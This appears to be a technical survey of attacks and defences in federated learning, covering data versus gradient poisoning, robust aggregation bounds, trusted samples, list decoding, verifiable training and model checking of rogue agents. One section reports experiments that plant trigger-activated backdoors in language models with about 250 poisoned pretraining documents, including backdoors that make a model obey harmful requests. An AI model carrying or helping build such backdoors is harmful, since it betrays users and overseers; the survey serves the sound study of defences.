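In 2022 Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in some systems false data can do as much harm as false gradients. They studied personalised learning, in which each participant trains its own model and the shared model lies between them. Suppose there are nine honest participants and one attacker, and the shared model is the average of their ten models. The honest participants have enough data to fix their own models at 1. To make the shared model −10, the attacker needs its own model to be −109. It cannot send that number directly, but it can label many examples as a model with the value −109 would. Training on those examples produces the model it needs.

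The general proof starts with any gradient attack whose messages converge. It finds a model that would yield the same final gradient, and then data that would produce that model. The theorem requires convex losses and a system that learns any participant's preferred model once that participant supplies enough data. Linear and logistic regression meet both conditions.

In linear regression, an attacker needs only one false example to steer the shared model. The example's features must grow in proportion to the number of participants and its label with the square of that number, so a simple check for outliers could catch it. The attacker can avoid the check by using many examples of ordinary size. In a test on handwritten digits, 2,000 false examples steered the shared model despite 60,000 honest ones.

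The attack works because the system penalises the squared distance between the shared model and each participant's model, so more distant models have more influence on the shared model. Farhadkhani and colleagues also tried penalising the unsquared distance, which limits each participant's influence much as the geometric median does. With that penalty, the gradient version of their attack failed.

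Their theorem does not cover whole neural networks, because many different parameter settings produce the same network and there is no single preferred model to recover. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested networks experimentally in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. Their attacker chooses a harmful gradient, then searches for images whose true gradient is close to it. An exact match may not exist, because a small colour image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers and a network usually has far more parameters.

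The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, training collapsed in three of four runs when 1% of each batch was false. MultiKrum, set to tolerate 10%, failed at 5% because it accepted about nine in ten of the gradients from false images.

False images still did less damage than false gradients. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update, false gradients reduced accuracy to chance level at a share of 1%. Even at 20%, false images lowered the best accuracy only from 67% to between 61% and 63%, though training took at least four times as long to reach that lower peak. The attacker in these tests could see the current model and make new images at every step. The results therefore apply to systems that accept fresh data during training, and are weaker evidence about participants who must choose their data in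 advance.

### When the plain mean does better

Peng and colleagues conclude that the plain mean can be more robust than the robust rules under label poisoning, which seems to contradict the results above. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average. The f poisoned messages then move the mean of all n messages by at most (f/n) · A, or a tenth of A if 10% of participants are poisoned. This bound holds for any compromised share below 100%, although above one half the error may be too large for the model to be useful.

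In classification, false labels cannot make A arbitrarily large. Softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, predicts a probability for each class. An example's gradient for a class is its features multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. This difference lies between −1 and 1, so a false label can reverse the gradient but cannot make it arbitrarily long. When a model predicts a quantity with squared error, the gradient has no such limit because it grows with the gap between prediction and label. If the model predicts blood pressure, for example, a hospital can make the gradient as large as it wants by reporting false values such as one million.

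The error of a robust rule depends instead on ξ, the largest distance between any honest gradient and the honest average. Peng and colleagues give bounds on the squared error. When A and ξ are about equal and the poisoned share is 10%, these bounds, ignoring constants, are 0.01ξ² for the mean, 0.016ξ² for the trimmed mean and 0.1ξ² for centred clipping. At 40%, they are 0.16ξ² for the mean and 4ξ² for the trimmed mean. Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that treats all participants alike can guarantee a bound smaller than the order of (f/n)² times the smaller of A² and ξ².

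If all participants have similar data, ξ is close to zero and a robust rule makes almost no error, while the mean can still be off by up to (f/n) · A. If each honest participant has examples of only one class, ξ is about as large as A. Gradients from mislabelled data then look no more unusual than honest ones, and a robust rule mainly discards useful information.

Experiments with ten participants, one of them poisoned, showed the same pattern. The poisoned participant relabelled each handwritten digit b as 9 − b. When everyone had a random sample of the digits, softmax regression was less accurate with the mean than with the robust rules. When each participant had examples of only one digit, the mean gave the highest accuracy, though still lower than training without an attack.

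*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the argument to gossip. It finds that robust rules do not consistently outperform a weighted mean there either, and that the mean's robustness does not depend on the network's shape. Thresholds for Byzantine participants in gossip, by contrast, depend heavily on connectivity.

### Why both results hold

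The two sides make different assumptions about how far false data can push a gradient. In the equivalence theorem, the attacker can choose features as well as labels, and so can reach any target. Peng and colleagues assume that A is limited, an assumption that is realistic for mislabelled examples in classification but not for false data in general.

The two papers also measure heterogeneity differently. Farhadkhani and colleagues' 2024 paper limits the average squared distance from the honest mean to G², while Peng and colleagues limit every honest participant's distance to ξ. Suppose 80 honest participants send 0, ten honest ones send z, and ten more are compromised. Then z can be as large as 3.2G under the first limit and 1.1ξ under the second. Limiting only the average allows a small honest group to be far from the rest, and the server cannot tell that group apart from attackers. This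 is why the error floor is proportional to f/n in Farhadkhani and colleagues' paper and to (f/n)² in Peng and colleagues'.

The mean is therefore a reasonable choice for a classifier if participants' data differ greatly and attackers can change only labels. If the server cannot enforce that limit on attackers, the mean is risky, because a single participant can ruin the model by sending an arbitrary gradient.

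### Performance on unseen data

These results concern how well a model fits the training data. False data and arbitrary messages do have different effects on generalisation error, the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*. They use uniform stability, which measures how much the loss on any input can change if one honest training example is replaced and training is repeated. Limiting this change also limits the expected generalisation error.

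Robust aggregation rules can magnify the effect of one training example. Suppose three participants send gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99, the last computed from false data, and the server averages the two closest values. These are 0 and 0.99, so the average is about 0.5. If changing one example moves the first participant's gradient from 0 to −0.02, the closest pair becomes −0.02 and −1, and the average becomes about −0.5, reversing the direction of the update.

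A Byzantine participant can do more damage. Suppose the two honest participants send 1 and −1, the largest gradients the loss allows, and the rogue sends 2. The closest pair is 1 and 2, so the server averages them to 1.5, which is larger than any true gradient. The rogue can also watch the honest messages and switch to a huge value once it notices the changed example. The server then ignores the rogue's value, and the result drops to about 0. An attacker with a fixed set of false data can do neither.

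Boudou and colleagues analyse a rule that averages the n − f gradients with the smallest spread. For convex losses, attackers add the following terms to the stability bound, up to constant factors:

| Compromised share | False data only | Arbitrary messages |
|---|---|---|
| Below one third | f/(n − f) | At most √(f/(n − f)) |
| From one third to some distance below one half | f/(n − f) | √(f/(n − f)) |
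| Close to one half | f/(n − f) | At least √(f/(n − 2f)) |

When 49 of 100 participants are compromised, the term is 0.96 for false data and at least 4.9 for arbitrary messages, ignoring constants. The term for false data still matters. If ten of 100 participants have false data and each participant has 1,000 examples, it makes the bound about 11,000 times as large as it would be for plain averaging without attackers.

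The change at one third comes from the attack used in the proof. The honest participants form two equal camps, and the Byzantine participants try to make the rule discard one camp entirely. Because the rule keeps n − f messages, the Byzantine participants and the other camp must together supply all of them, which is possible only if f is at least n/3. Training does not fail at this threshold, which is unrelated to the one-third ceiling for gossip.

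When fewer than one third of participants are attackers, Boudou and colleagues leave open whether arbitrary messages are worse than corrupted data by more than a constant factor. In a simulation with 15 participants, arbitrary messages were clearly worse for every number of attackers from one to seven.

The two kinds of attacker differ here, although they cause the same order of error on the training data, because a stability proof compares two training runs. A Byzantine participant can behave differently in each run, while false data stay the same in both. A proof about training error depends only on the distance between the server's update and the honest average, and false data can make that distance as large, up to a constant, as arbitrary messages can.

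Boudou and colleagues therefore recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which let a participant show that its gradients come from data it committed to in advance, without revealing the data. Such proofs would limit a Byzantine participant to corrupting its data. That would improve the guarantee for unseen data, but the server would still need an honest majority and a robust rule.

### How privacy noise affects the attacker

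Participants who do not trust the server can add random noise to their gradients to hide individual examples. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) builds on the stability results to study how this noise affects Byzantine attacks. A little noise makes generalisation worse, because it increases the spread of the honest messages and so makes malicious ones harder to detect. With enough noise, attackers can no longer tell whether a particular example is present, so they cannot time their switch, and the generalisation error falls towards zero. A low generalisation error does not mean that the model is good, because a model that learns almost nothing performs about equally badly on its training data and on new data.

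The paper also adds to what is known when fewer than one third of participants are corrupted. Apart from the noise term, its lower bound contains f/(n − 2f) below one third and the square root of f/(n − 2f) from one third upwards. Both equal 1 at exactly one third, so the bound changes form without a jump. The noise term contains the square root on both sides of one third, so with enough noise the square-root dependence is unavoidable at smaller shares too.

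In experiments with seven participants, the attack was much more severe with three attackers than with two. This is consistent with a change at one third, but three is also the largest possible minority of seven, so the increase could instead reflect the general deterioration near one half.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

All these bounds depend on the compromised share, but experiments on language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples may matter more for backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each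 training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

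Like the backdoors described earlier, this one does not refute the thresholds for untargeted attacks, because those thresholds limit only the average loss on honest data. The trigger rarely occurs in those data, so extra clean text would do little to teach the model to ignore it. The experiments used a single training set, with no separate participants and no robust rule. If 100 participants trained such a model together, one of them could hold all 250 documents, and the compromised share would be only 1%.

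The poisoned share of the training data does matter for untargeted damage to language models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse models predict clean text after training on corrupted data. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, roughly follows a power of the poisoned share. Adding more clean text to the same amount of poison therefore reduces this damage.

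The near-constant number of poisoned documents may not apply to every backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, though they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests backdoors for AI agents and includes that later training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Lowering the poisoned share of the same training set also lowers the number of poisoned documents, so this comparison does not show which one made the difference.

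## Proofs for an honest minority

If half or more of the participants are compromised, no server that relies only on their messages can guarantee a good model. An attacker can easily reach that share by registering many false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Designers can still make learning possible by giving the server data it can trust, checking the participants' calculations, or accepting several candidate models instead of one. An honest participant can also ignore everyone else and train alone.

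### A small clean sample

The most common addition is to give the server a small set of examples known to be correct. In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server computes its own update from fewer than 100 such examples. In each round, it gives every participant a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the participant's update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then scales the participants' updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by their trust scores.

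Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). Three honest participants send (0.8, 0.6), and seven rogues send (−100, 0). The rogues' updates point the opposite way from the server's, so they score zero and the result is the honest update. The rogues do more harm by sending (0.8, −0.6), which earns the same score as an honest update. The result is then (0.8, −0.24), so the first parameter moves correctly but the second moves the wrong way. An attacker can still cause damage in directions the sample gives no information about.

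In tests by Cao and colleagues, a classifier of handwritten digits had a 4% error rate when 60% of participants were malicious, the same as plain averaging without an attack. An older method, Zeno (2019), also scored updates on a sample held by the server. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues found a mistake in Zeno's convergence proof (*Bant*, 2026). The proof treats the loss on the sample as an unbiased estimate of the true loss, but the server has already used the same sample to choose the new model, so the loss on the sample tends to be lower than the true loss.

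In Bant, the server calculates how much a step along each gradient would lower the loss on its own sample, and weights the gradient by that reduction. It ignores any gradient that would raise the loss. The weights also carry over part of their earlier values, so an honest participant does not lose all its influence after one noisy gradient. The proof needs only one honest participant, and Molodtsov and colleagues count the server, which holds the sample, as an honest device.

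### What the sample guarantees

Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, analyse a related method that scores gradients by their alignment with the sample's gradient. Let g be the average honest gradient and g₀ the gradient on the sample. Two numbers, η₀ and η₁, describe the mismatch between them:

‖g₀ − g‖² ≤ η₀ + η₁ · ‖g‖².

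If participants send their gradients uncompressed, the average of ‖g‖² over T steps is at most

2η₀/(1 − η₁) + 2γLG²/(1 − η₁) + 4D/(γβ(1 − η₁)T) · n/(n − f).

Here γ is the step size, L bounds the curvature of the sample's loss, D is how far that loss starts above its minimum, and β is the weight of the newest scores. The compromised share appears only in the last term, which shrinks as training continues. With 90 of 100 participants compromised, that term takes ten times as many steps to shrink as it would with none compromised, but the residual error is the same.

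Differences between honest participants also matter less with trusted data than without it. The G² term shrinks as the step size does, and B only limits how large the steps may be. With B² = 2, the largest permitted step is a third of what it would be with B = 0, whereas without trusted data the same B lowers the threshold to one quarter.

The bound now depends on the mismatch between the sample and the honest data, as it depended before on the honest share. Suppose the sample contains no information about a parameter in dispute, so g₀ is always zero. The mismatch is then ‖g‖², which requires η₁ = 1, and the bound becomes infinite. If the gradients are bounded, one can choose a large η₀ instead, but the guaranteed error is then large. In Bant, the sample comes from one device's data, and the bound contains a permanent error of 3G² for the difference between that device and the others, plus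 an error that falls roughly in proportion to the number of examples in the sample.

Shestakov and colleagues tested the effect of the sample with ten participants, six of whom had reversed the order of their labels. The task was to sort small photographs into ten classes. With 1,500 sample images from all ten classes, accuracy reached 84%. Turning the sample images grey reduced it only to 83%. When the sample covered five classes, accuracy peaked at 83% but fell to 64% by the last round. With two classes, it never exceeded 16%, compared with 10% for random guessing. A two-class sample favours a model that always predicts one of those two classes, so honest updates can look harmful.

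Their tests also give a less favourable picture of the older methods. On the same kind of photographs, FLTrust reached 70% accuracy when 60% of participants reversed their labels, but fell to chance when 40% sent random vectors. Zeno reached 36% under the first attack and chance under the second, while the new method reached 86% and 62%. A subtle attack that keeps malicious gradients within the honest spread still held the new method to 54%.

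### How much the sample must settle

*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a clean sample of only 100 examples can help protect a model with thousands of parameters. The server first discards gradients that are very likely to be malicious. It then finds the directions in which the remaining gradients vary most, because attackers who shift the average also increase the variation. It uses the gradient from the clean sample only in those directions, and the participants' average in all others.

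The proof requires the sample to settle slightly more than 8/α directions, where α is the honest share of participants. If 10% are honest, that is just over 80 directions, even for a model with 10,000 parameters.

If all honest data come from the same distribution, the error in the gradient is at most of the order of

(σ/√α) · (1/√N₀ + 1/√N),

where N₀ is the number of clean examples, N is the number each participant holds, and σ measures the variation between examples. This applies if the compromised participants are a random selection. If the attacker chooses whom to corrupt after seeing their gradients, N becomes αN. Liu, Huang and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same order, so no other method can do much better in general. Reducing the honest share from 50% to 5% multiplies the error by about three in the random case.

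The result has two demanding conditions. The attacker must not know the clean examples, and the number of participants must be at least on the order of the number of parameters divided by α, the honest fraction. A model with 10,000 parameters and 10% honest participants would need on the order of 100,000 participants.

### Who supplies the clean data

Molodtsov and colleagues object to earlier methods because giving the server a representative sample of everyone's data seems to defeat the purpose of federated learning. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) responds that an institution can build the sample without participants' private records, by using data it already owns or by collecting a few examples with consent and checking them by hand.

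Using a public sample addresses the privacy problem but makes a mismatch with the participants' data more likely. If only three hospitals in a network treat a rare disease, a public sample may contain no cases of it, and the server may then treat updates from those hospitals as suspect, even though their data are the most useful. *FL-OA* (2026) considers having a third party hold the sample and audit the updates. The server then needs no data of its own, but the paper notes that the auditor's data will still differ from the participants', which makes malicious updates harder to detect.

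*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) allows the sample to be small, synthetic or from a different distribution. It only has to be good enough for the server to filter out enough malicious updates that honest ones form a majority of the rest. The server then applies a robust rule. But whoever supplies the sample becomes a single point of failure, since an attacker who corrupts it can make the server reject honest updates.

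### Returning several models

A server without trusted data can still narrow the answer to a short list. Suppose a quarter of the participants are honest and report 0, while the compromised participants split into three groups of that same size that report 10, 20 and 30. The server cannot tell which group is honest, but it can return all four values and guarantee that one of them is right. This approach is called list-decodable learning, after the list decoding of error-correcting codes, in which a decoder returns a short list of possible messages.

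*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to federated learning. The server keeps a list of q models. In each round it picks one model and one participant at random, and the participant trains that model and returns it. The server adds the returned model to the list, making q + 1 candidates. Every participant votes for the candidate with the lowest loss on its own validation data, and the server removes the candidate with the fewest votes.

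The vote determines how long the list must be. The least popular of q + 1 candidates receives at most a share of 1/(q + 1) of the votes. If the honest participants all vote for the same model and make up more than that share, the server cannot remove it. The list therefore needs at least 1/α models, rounded down. With 14 honest participants among 35, two models are enough, because the least popular of the three candidates in each vote has at most 11 votes, while the honest choice has at least 14.

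Honest participants may disagree because each has only a small validation set. If each estimate of a model's loss is accurate with probability p, the proof requires α · p^(q+1) to exceed 1/(q + 1), where α is the honest fraction and q is the number of models in the list. With 40% honest, p must exceed about 94% for two models and about 87% for four. The number of participants also matters, since a small group may be unlucky. With 40% honest, two models and p = 98%, the bound requires 134 participants to keep the risk of losing the best model below 1% over 1,000 rounds.

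Progress is slow because a round is sure to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest participant. The probability of this is at least α/q, where α is the honest share of participants and q is the number of models. This lower bound is one in five with 40% honest participants and two models, and one in a hundred with 10% honest participants and ten models. The convergence proof assumes that participants have similar data, that the loss is strongly convex, and that the server knows a lower limit on the honest share.

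In a test with 35 participants, 21 of them malicious, LiD-FL reached at least 71% accuracy on handwritten characters under six attacks. The median and three other rules fell to 5% or less under several of these attacks. LiD-FL's figures are for the best model on its list, which somebody still has to identify. An honest participant can do this by testing each model on its own data, but a member of the public without data cannot. A server with a few clean examples could choose for everyone, although Liu, Huang and colleagues found that their direct method needs fewer clean examples than choosing from a list.

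### Voting over random groups

Voting can also protect individual predictions, although this method requires an honest majority. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) train many separate models, each on a random group of k participants. The models vote on how to classify each input, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction. A malicious participant can corrupt only the models whose groups include it.

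With n participants and f of them malicious, the chance c that a group contains no malicious participant is

c = C(n − f, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k participants from n. For 1,000 participants, 20 of them malicious, and groups of ten, c is about 82%. In the worst case, the other 18% of the models all switch their votes from the correct label to the runner-up. The leader loses 18 percentage points and the runner-up gains 18, so the prediction is safe if the original lead was more than 37 points. In general, the lead must exceed 2(1 − c).

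Even when all models agree, which gives the largest possible lead of 100 points, more than half of the groups must contain no malicious participants. With 1,000 participants and groups of ten, this allows at most 66 malicious participants. The server cannot train a model on every possible group, so Cao, Jia and Gong trained 500 models and allowed for sampling error, which lowers the limit to 60. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the guaranteed accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious participants and, consistent with this limit, reached zero at 61.

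Training on smaller groups tolerates more attackers. In a data set with 30 smartphone users, the researchers trained a model on each of the 435 possible pairs. By the formula, the limit is eight malicious users, which leaves 231 pairs clean, more than half. The guaranteed accuracy reached zero at nine. With groups of one, the limit rises to just under half of the participants, but each model learns from only one participant's data, which is very little. No group size gives a guarantee when half or more of the participants are malicious.

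The guarantee is stronger than a bound on average loss because it applies to each input individually. It also covers backdoors. If the vote on a picture with an attacker's mark is decisive enough, malicious participants cannot have changed the label. Cao, Jia and Gong prove that the guarantee cannot cover a larger number of malicious participants without assumptions about how each group trains. A robust aggregation rule within the groups might therefore help, but a proof would have to account for that rule.

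### Repeating the work

When several machines can perform the same calculation, a server can compare their results instead of judging whether a gradient looks plausible. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) assigns each gradient to 2f + 1 participants, where f is the number of compromised participants, and accepts the majority answer. With 105 participants, ten of them compromised, the server can form five groups of 21. Each group has at least 11 honest members, who all send the same answer, so the resulting model is identical to one trained without attackers.

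They also prove that fewer copies cannot guarantee this result. If only 2f participants compute a gradient and half of them are compromised, the server may receive f copies of the right answer and f copies of a false one. Tolerating ten compromised participants therefore means doing 21 times as much work, and the method still needs an honest majority in each group.

Refereed delegation needs only one honest participant, because a referee settles disagreements by checking a tiny part of the calculation instead of counting votes. Cryptographers developed the method for ordinary computer programs, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to machine learning. Several trainers run the same training program on the same data. At regular intervals, they record a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes.

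Suppose two trainers disagree after a million steps. Each sends the referee 100 hashes, and the referee finds the first interval of 10,000 steps in which the hashes differ. The trainers repeat that interval and send 100 more hashes, which narrows the dispute to 100 steps, and a third round narrows it to one. The referee then compares the individual operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, until it finds one where the trainers agree on the inputs but not the output. It repeats this operation and rejects the trainer with the wrong answer.

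One honest trainer can expose nine others who collude on a false result, because the data are fixed and the calculation has one right answer. If all ten collude, they can submit the same false result and nobody disputes it. The ceiling of one half comes from a different problem, in which participants disagree about whose data are real.

The method at least doubles the computation required. Honest trainers must also produce exactly the same bits, but different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order, which increased training time for a language model with one billion parameters by 67% on one graphics processor and by 374% on a smaller one. They estimate that delegation takes less than ten times as much computation in total as ordinary training, while a cryptographic proof of the whole calculation would take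 at least 10,000 times as much. The referee needs access to the training data, so this approach suits networks that train on public data better than hospitals with private records.

### Proving that the rules were followed

Cryptographic proofs are more practical for short calculations such as aggregation. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check the server. Participants publish commitments, which fix their updates without revealing them. The server excludes updates that point too far from the average, combines the rest and proves that it did both correctly. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the updates, and this took minutes at the scale tested, but the server still sees every update.

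A correct calculation can still produce a bad model. Suppose four honest participants send 1 and six malicious ones send −1. The average is −0.2, which is farther from the honest updates, so the server excludes them as outliers and produces a valid proof that it followed the rule. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore assume that at most half of the participants are malicious.

Other proofs check participants' updates while hiding them from the server. In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), each participant splits its update into encrypted shares, and the others jointly verify that it satisfies a public rule. The rule can limit the update's length, for example, or compare the update with a clean sample. Some of the participants doing the checking may be malicious, so the system must be able to recover the correct result from their answers. This requires roughly 3f < n, meaning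 that fewer than about a third of participants are compromised.

None of these checks detects data poisoning, because the participant calculates correctly on false data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems in which small devices delegate their training to other machines, notes that a proof covers only the conditions written into it. Unless designers add further conditions, a valid proof of training does not show that the participant was authorised to use the data, that it did all the assigned work, or that the result is new.

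### When joining is better than training alone

An honest participant can avoid every attack by training only on its own data, so a shared model is worthwhile only if it performs better than that. The guarantees for trust scores do not show that it does. If the server ignored the participants and trained on its own sample until g₀ was zero, ‖g‖² would be at most η₀/(1 − η₁), by the definition of the mismatch. This is half the permanent error in Shestakov and colleagues' bound for training with all participants. Their theorem therefore limits the harm a malicious majority can do without showing that the honest minority improves the model.

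The evidence that it helps comes from their experiments. The next table compares training on the clean sample alone with joint training when 60% of participants had reversed their labels.

| Clean images | Best accuracy, sample alone | Best accuracy, joint training | Last-round accuracy, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 84% | 68% |
| 500 | 44% | 84% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 84% | 62% |
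| 1,500 | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 65% | 84% | 84% |

The server gains a lot here, although with a small sample it has to stop training at the right time. An honest participant may gain less, because each held about 5,000 images, more than any of the server's samples. The table does not show how well a participant would have done alone.

The bounds from Liu, Huang and colleagues allow a more direct comparison between joining and training alone if honest participants' data are alike. In one example, the model has 10,000 parameters, every participant and the server hold N examples, and only 10% of participants are honest. A gradient from N clean examples alone can have a squared error of 10,000 · σ²/N. With a very large number of participants, the joint method limits the error to about 2,640 · σ²/N if the compromised participants are a random selection, and to about 6,240 · σ²/N if the attacker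 selects them. Joining therefore gives a lower error limit even when 90% of participants are compromised, and the advantage grows with the size of the model. With 1,000 parameters, the guarantee would be worse than training alone.

When participants' data differ, a shared model can be less accurate for some of them even without attackers. Suppose a hospital's own model has an expected squared error of 1 because the hospital has few patients, and the best model for the whole network has a squared distance of 3 from the best model for this hospital. Adopting the shared model would raise the hospital's error from 1 to 3, but the hospital may still benefit from personalised learning, which combines the two models. Giving the shared model a weight of λ produces an error of 3λ² + (1 − λ)², which reaches its minimum of 0.75 at λ = 1/4. This is lower than the error of either model alone.

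An attacker can exploit a fixed weight. If it pushes the shared model to a squared distance of 100, the same weight of 1/4 gives the hospital an error of about 6.8. The hospital can protect itself by holding out some of its data, testing different weights on that data, including zero, and using the one that performs best. With 1,000 held-out examples and a model that is about 85% accurate, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is small enough to reveal a badly damaged model. This protection does not depend on how many other participants are honest, but it leaves less data for training and is unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the hospital's records.

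## Model checking the power of a rogue agent

The proofs described so far apply to networks of any size, but only if the aggregation rule is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Model checking can handle more complicated rules, but only in one small system at a time. A researcher specifies the system's states and permitted moves exactly, and a program checks whether a stated property holds in every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the program can usually print the moves that led to the failure. Otherwise, the program has proved the property for that system, though not for a larger one.

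The main obstacle is the number of states. Suppose each participant can be in one of four phases, with a model at one of three quality levels. One participant then has 12 possible states, five have about 250,000 combined states, and ten have about 62 billion.

### Strategies as formulas

Ordinary temporal logic describes what happens as a system runs, such as whether a property holds always (written G) or at some point (written F). Whether an attack succeeds also depends on who makes which choices, so researchers use alternating-time temporal logic, which adds an operator for what a group can ensure. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true if the group A has a strategy that ensures γ whatever everyone else does.

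*Trust Topologies in Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, 2023) illustrates the operator with two robots that can each push a carriage or wait. The carriage has three positions on a loop. It moves to another position if only one robot pushes, and stays where it is if both push or both wait. When the carriage starts at position 0, robot 1 has no strategy that forces it to reach position 1, but has one that keeps it away from position 1 forever.

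The question of how many honest participants are enough can be written in the same way:

⟨⟨H⟩⟩ F(shared ∧ qualityᵢ > k for every i in H)

Here H is the group of honest participants, k is a quality level, and "shared" is true once the participants have exchanged models. The formula is true if the honest participants can guarantee that they all have a model better than k at some point after sharing, whatever the intruder does. To find a threshold, a researcher would check smaller and smaller honest groups until the formula became false. If positions in the network matter, each possible honest group needs its own check, and there are ten such groups when two of five participants are compromised.

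### Personal AI agents in a ring

*Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023) applies this logic to a proposed design in which everyone has a personal AI agent that learns from its owner's data and exchanges models with other agents by gossip. The paper suggests checking whether "a certain threshold of non-compromised agents is sufficient" to prevent an attack, which is the honest group's question above, but it reports results only for the intruder's strategies.

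In their model, each agent goes through three phases:

- It gathers data and ends up with too little, enough or too much.
- It trains a model, whose quality is a whole number from 0 to 2. Quality rises by 1 if training goes well and falls by 1 if the agent trains too little or too much.
- It receives a model from the previous agent in a ring, merges it with its own and sends the result to the next agent. Agents with even numbers send before they receive, because if everyone waited to receive first, nobody would ever send.

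An agent can skip gathering or training, and after sharing it can train again.

There are two possible intruders. An impersonator takes the place of one agent, does no training and can give its model any quality from 0 to 2. A man in the middle intercepts models in transit and can pass them on to other agents.

Kurpiewski and colleagues checked two formulas for each intruder:

- **Hold down all:** ⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩ G(shared → every qualityᵢ ≤ k)
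- **Hold down one:** ⟨⟨intruder⟩⟩ G(shared → at least one qualityᵢ ≤ k)

They used STV, a model checker for strategies. The first formula was false and the second was true in every system they could check.

| Agents | States with impersonator | States with man in the middle | Can hold down all | Can hold down one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 886 | not reported | no | yes |
| 3 | 79,806 | 23,966 | no | yes |
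| 4 | 6,538,103 | 4,798,302 | no | yes |
| 5 | 93,581,930 | 71,529,973 | no | yes |
| 6 | timed out | timed out | unknown | unknown |

With five agents and an impersonator, each formula took more than seven hours to check on a server with 96 processors and 991 GB of memory. The time limit was eight hours.

These results do not show a threshold. They were the same whether the impersonator was one of two agents or one of five, and no system had more than one intruder.

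### Reading the two results

Kurpiewski and colleagues draw different conclusions from the same table in the two versions of their paper. In the conference proceedings, they conclude that an intruder can hold back some agents, because the second formula is true, but not all of them, because the first is false. This matches the formulas. In the preprint, they take the falsity of the first formula as evidence that attacks can hold back some agents, and the truth of the second as a guarantee that at least one agent will get a good model. But the second formula is true when an intruder can succeed, so it cannot guarantee anything to the honest agents.

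Even with the correct pairing, the positive result is hard to reconcile with the model as described. According to the text, merging two models gives the higher of their qualities, so a message cannot make an agent's model worse. The level k must be below 2, since otherwise the intruder would trivially keep everyone at or below k. In one possible run, every honest agent trains its own model above k, and no later message can undo this. The intruder therefore has no strategy that always keeps an honest agent at or below k, and the second formula should be false.

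One possible explanation is that the formulas, as printed, cover agents 1 to n, including the impersonator. It can keep its own quality at 0, which would make the second formula true whatever happened to the honest agents. The row for two agents suggests this, because if one of them is an impersonator, only one honest agent remains, and keeping down the quality of all honest agents is the same as keeping down the quality of at least one. The two formulas should then have the same answer, but the first is false and the second is true.

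This would not explain the result for the man in the middle, which is not one of the numbered agents. That result may depend on how models merge. The text specifies the maximum, but a comment in the code mentions the average, and the line itself uses an unexplained percent sign. With averaging, merging with a model of quality 0 would lower a model of quality 2 to 1. The text also allows agents to reject a poor model, but the printed code does not include this option.

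The printed code also appears to contain an error in the training phase. A model improves only if a counter is exactly 1 when training stops. For an agent with enough data, each training step adds 2 to the counter, so the first step already overtrains the model. An agent can improve its model only if it starts gathering data, collects none and trains for one step. This probably does not change the two results, because agents can still reach every quality level, but it means the program checked a different learning process from the one described in the text.

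*Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) gives better evidence that one intruder can hold back an honest agent. Jamroga and Kim rebuilt the ring for UPPAAL, a widely used model checker, and fixed the impersonator's strategy in advance so that it always sends a model of the lowest quality. Their formula, which excludes the impersonator, is true if the honest agents are never all finished with a quality of 2.

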